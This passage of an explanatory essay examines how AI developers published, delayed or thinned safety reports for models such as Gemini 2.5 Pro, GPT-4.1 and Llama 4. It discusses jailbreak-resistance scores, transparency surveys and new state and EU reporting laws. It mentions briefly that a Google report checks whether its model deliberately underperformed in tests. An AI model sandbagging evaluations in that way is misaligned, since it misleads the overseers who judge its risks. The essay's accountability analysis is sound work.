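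OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers four kinds of text-only tests, which measure whether a model produces forbidden content, whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), how often it makes factual errors, and whose instructions it follows when they conflict.

eWeek reported several of GPT-4.1's scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers in the standard tests and 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people. On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, it scored only 0.23, lower than o3 and GPT-4o mini. That does not mean that 77% of all jailbreaks worked. For each harmful request, OpenAI counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques it tries, so the score describes how the model copes with an attacker who has found the right method. It is still a poor result, and one that developers could have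 used in April.

The hub's one advantage over a system card is that OpenAI can update it, so customers can see how a model performs months after its release and compare it with others on the same tests. But the hub is much narrower. None of its four categories covers dangerous capabilities, and it does not explain why OpenAI considered a model safe enough to release. OpenAI described the hub as a "snapshot" containing only some of its tests and advised readers to consider it alongside the system cards, but there was no system card for GPT-4.1.

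OpenAI also wrote that system cards describe a model's safety "at launch", but even before GPT-4.1 it had not always published them by then. In February 2025 it released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing the system card. Like the first users of Gemini 2.5 Pro, early customers of deep research used it without a safety report.

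## Whether the lapses were a pattern, and what the law now requires

Like Google and OpenAI, Meta published too little that spring. The card it released with its Llama 4 models in April 2025 was about as long and detailed as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Fortune reported that safety experts criticised that card too. Meta arguably needed a fuller report than Google did, because it let anyone download Llama 4 and retrain it, which can remove a model's safeguards. It also could not recall the downloaded copies if someone later discovered a danger.

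xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late with a different document. In Seoul it had promised a general safety framework by the French summit, which took place in February 2025. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still described xAI's framework as a draft. xAI released its flagship model Grok 4 that same month, so it launched the model about five months after the deadline for the policy that was supposed to govern such launches. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, does cite the framework.

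### What the surveys measured

Critics picked these examples because they looked bad, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem was. Several groups have tried to measure how often it happened.

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledge suggests that Google and OpenAI had better records than most. By the end of 2024, Google scored 77%, not far behind OpenAI, and Meta scored 67%. But OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations, whereas all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues also judged each company mainly on its flagship model, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's flagship.

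*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) comes closest to answering the question that the TechCrunch stories raised. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, one of which was whether the company had tested its flagship model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI passed that indicator, although 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. The index judged Google on Gemini 2.5 and Meta on Llama 4, and both failed. It judged OpenAI on o3, which had a system card. Google's lateness was therefore normal for the industry, although most of the industry had not promised the White House a report on every major release.

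The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team made several indicators stricter and left only 9 of the 100 unchanged. Those changes could easily account for Google's six-point drop, but Meta's 29-point drop is harder to explain that way. The index also measures openness much more than safety. IBM came first with 95 points, and only ten indicators deal with a model's risks and the measures against them.

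*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) looked beyond the leading companies, examining 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% of the cards described the model's design and test scores. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, though a small model for a narrow task may not need much more.

The same researchers had three language models grade the public documents of 50 AI models for completeness, and xAI was among the leaders at about 80%. Wan and colleagues had given xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. Both results may be sound, because the two projects covered different Grok models and addressed different questions. But the automated graders checked only whether a document covered a topic in detail, and a company can write a detailed document without having run a good test.

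The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, comes closest to judging the tests themselves. It gives a panel of outside experts evidence on each company and averages their grades. In July 2025, only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. One reviewer had "very low confidence" that such tests were catching dangers in time. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave slightly better grades for risk assessment, but reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests and almost no genuinely independent review of any company's tests. The panel's membership changed between the two editions, so a rise of a grade or less may mean little.

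| Company | White House pledge, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Risk results published at release, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Risk assessment, July 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes (Claude 4) | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes (o3) | C | C+ |
| Google | 77% | No (Gemini 2.5) | C− | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | No (Llama 4) | D | D+ |
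| xAI | Did not sign | No (Grok 3) | F | D− |

On this evidence, Google and OpenAI were ahead of most of the industry, but the industry's standard was low. None of these surveys measured the time between each release and its report, so they cannot show whether delays became more common in 2025.

### Google and OpenAI after summer 2025

Google did much better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. It released the model on 18 November 2025, again as a preview, and that month published both a model card and the separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report gives dangerous-capability results in each of the framework's risk areas and explains the scenarios behind the tests. In it, Google also commits to a risk assessment for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which leaves little room to exempt experimental releases.

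In cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4. Google still concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical capability level, because it had solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish.

That conclusion may well be right, but Google had also changed its definition of the critical level. The old definition specified a tenfold cut in the cost of a serious attack, while the new one refers to "sufficient uplift" that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which an outsider can hardly check.

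Something similar happened with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an enhanced version of the previous model, had crossed the alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. Google says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which is a reasonable aim, but readers now have to work out whether a reassuring result reflects the model or the new threshold.

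Google published less about its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks as of February 2026. Google DeepMind puts full results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards, and for this model it gave only a summary of the severe-risk tests.

Gemini 4 Argon followed on 30 September 2026. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google first gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, so this time the release really was limited. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach on 13 October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), dated October, includes assessments of weapons and cyber risks, outside testing, and a section on whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests.

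OpenAI has also published reports that its argument about GPT-4.1 might have excused it from publishing. In May 2026 it issued a system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a lighter model than its best. It also issued one for GPT-6.2 Astra, a flagship model released in November 2026. OpenAI gave that model its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute (2026) concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that its own tests supported the rating.

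A model can pose risks inside the company before its release, so even a report published on release day can come late. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI finished some external testing only after a period of "broad internal use". The most obvious gaps in 2026, though, were at DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which all got an F for risk assessment because reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess.

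### Four laws

By 2026 the law required Google and OpenAI to report on safety. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Google and OpenAI signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the EU rules. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act.

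| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report on severe risks | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework; for each model, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | Under the code, a summary of the framework and of the model's safety report, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk |
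| What only the regulator sees | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical incidents | The full safety report on the model |
| When | At or before deployment | At or before release; up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

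A million-dollar fine under SB 53 is trivial for a company of Google's size, so the law depends more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit by California's attorney general. The European fine could run to billions, but the public there may see much less of what the company found.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law also covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

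Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

There is no good evidence that Wiggers's stories led to any of these laws. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, and SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

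### The spring 2025 releases under the new rules

Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules applied in spring 2025, and the EU gave companies until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. But the two releases are a good test of whether the laws close the gaps the pledges left.

SB 53 would probably have required a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, if Google had used enough computing power to train it. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, whatever it calls the release. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Google could have cited its wish for feedback. But it would have struggled to describe a free release to every user of its app as mainly an evaluation. If the exemption did not apply, the model card of 16 April would have been 22 days late, and it would still have broken the law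 because it had no results on catastrophic risks.

The exception may matter more for releases like that of Gemini 4 Argon. Cybersecurity partners who use a model to find weaknesses in their own systems are partly evaluating it and partly using it. If a court decided that they were mainly using it, a report would be due the day they got access.

Google's policy of reporting fully once per model family is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which requires a report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of a second Gemini 4 model on 10 November. If Carbon is above the threshold, the earlier report on Argon is not enough unless Google has extended it to cover Carbon's results.

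For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's comparison with o3 would have been irrelevant under SB 53, because the law's threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, whether or not the company has a better model. The total includes the computing power used to train any earlier model that GPT-4.1 was built on, and OpenAI has not published it. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in their final training runs, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the figure for o3 as "Not disclosed". Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether the law covers a model, and the word "frontier" in the pledges created much the same difficulty. A company that learns to train strong models with less computing power could also fall below the threshold and not have to publish a report.

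Even if SB 53 had covered GPT-4.1, the required report might not have helped most of the model's customers. The law is about catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and would not have required OpenAI to warn customers about their old system prompts.

The EU rules would have covered more models but required less public disclosure. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so GPT-4.1 is more likely to be above it, and a free preview counts as a release if the company supplies it in the course of business. Google would have owed the Commission a full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even with the 15 extra working days, that report would have been due before Google published its dangerous-capability results on 28 April. But the code does not require a public summary for a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed,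 and OpenAI might have used that exception for GPT-4.1.

### The case against detailed reports

The best argument for withholding details is security. A precise account of which questions about pathogens a model answers well could guide an attacker to its most useful answers. The laws allow companies to withhold such details. SB 53, for example, lets a company remove material to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets if it explains in general terms what it removed and why. But most of the details missing in spring 2025 were not sensitive in this way. Google later published its cyber scores without the challenges themselves, and nobody has shown that this helped an attacker.

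Trade secrets are a weaker reason. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed documents can expose a company's training methods and data sources. That is a fair reason to keep those parts short, but hardly a reason to withhold the result of a test for bioweapons knowledge. Companies can also share more than they tend to assume. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google had both cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

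Good documentation also takes staff and time, as Mamirov and colleagues note, and companies in a hurry give it lower priority. The work is a serious burden for a small developer. That is a less persuasive reason for poor documentation at a company that can afford to train a model above California's threshold, and SB 53 requires the risk summary only from such companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

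Wan and colleagues suggest a further motive that companies are less likely to mention. Publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people its model has harmed, while publishing capabilities helps sell the product. This would help explain why 12 companies published capability tests and only four published risk tests on time. It is also a good argument for a legal duty to report, which puts honest companies at less of a disadvantage against competitors that would rather stay silent.

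Another danger is that a company can satisfy a law on paper without learning anything about its model. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, has published a template for a safety framework, with sample wording and blank sections. It is based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The template is useful to a company that takes the work seriously, but a company that doesn't could fill in the blanks and produce a similar-looking document.

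Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues accept much of this case in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They write that many details relevant to safety are "legitimately confidential", and that outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret the rest. They propose letting independent auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with a company's books. For example, an auditor could have established when Google learned that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold, without publishing any test questions. Steven Adler, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-4.1, is a co-author of the paper.

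The paper warns that audits can also become a "checkbox exercise". It proposes four levels of assurance, but the top two, at which auditors would rely much less on what the company tells them, are not yet feasible. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois will have to deal with this conflict of interest when its audits begin in 2028.
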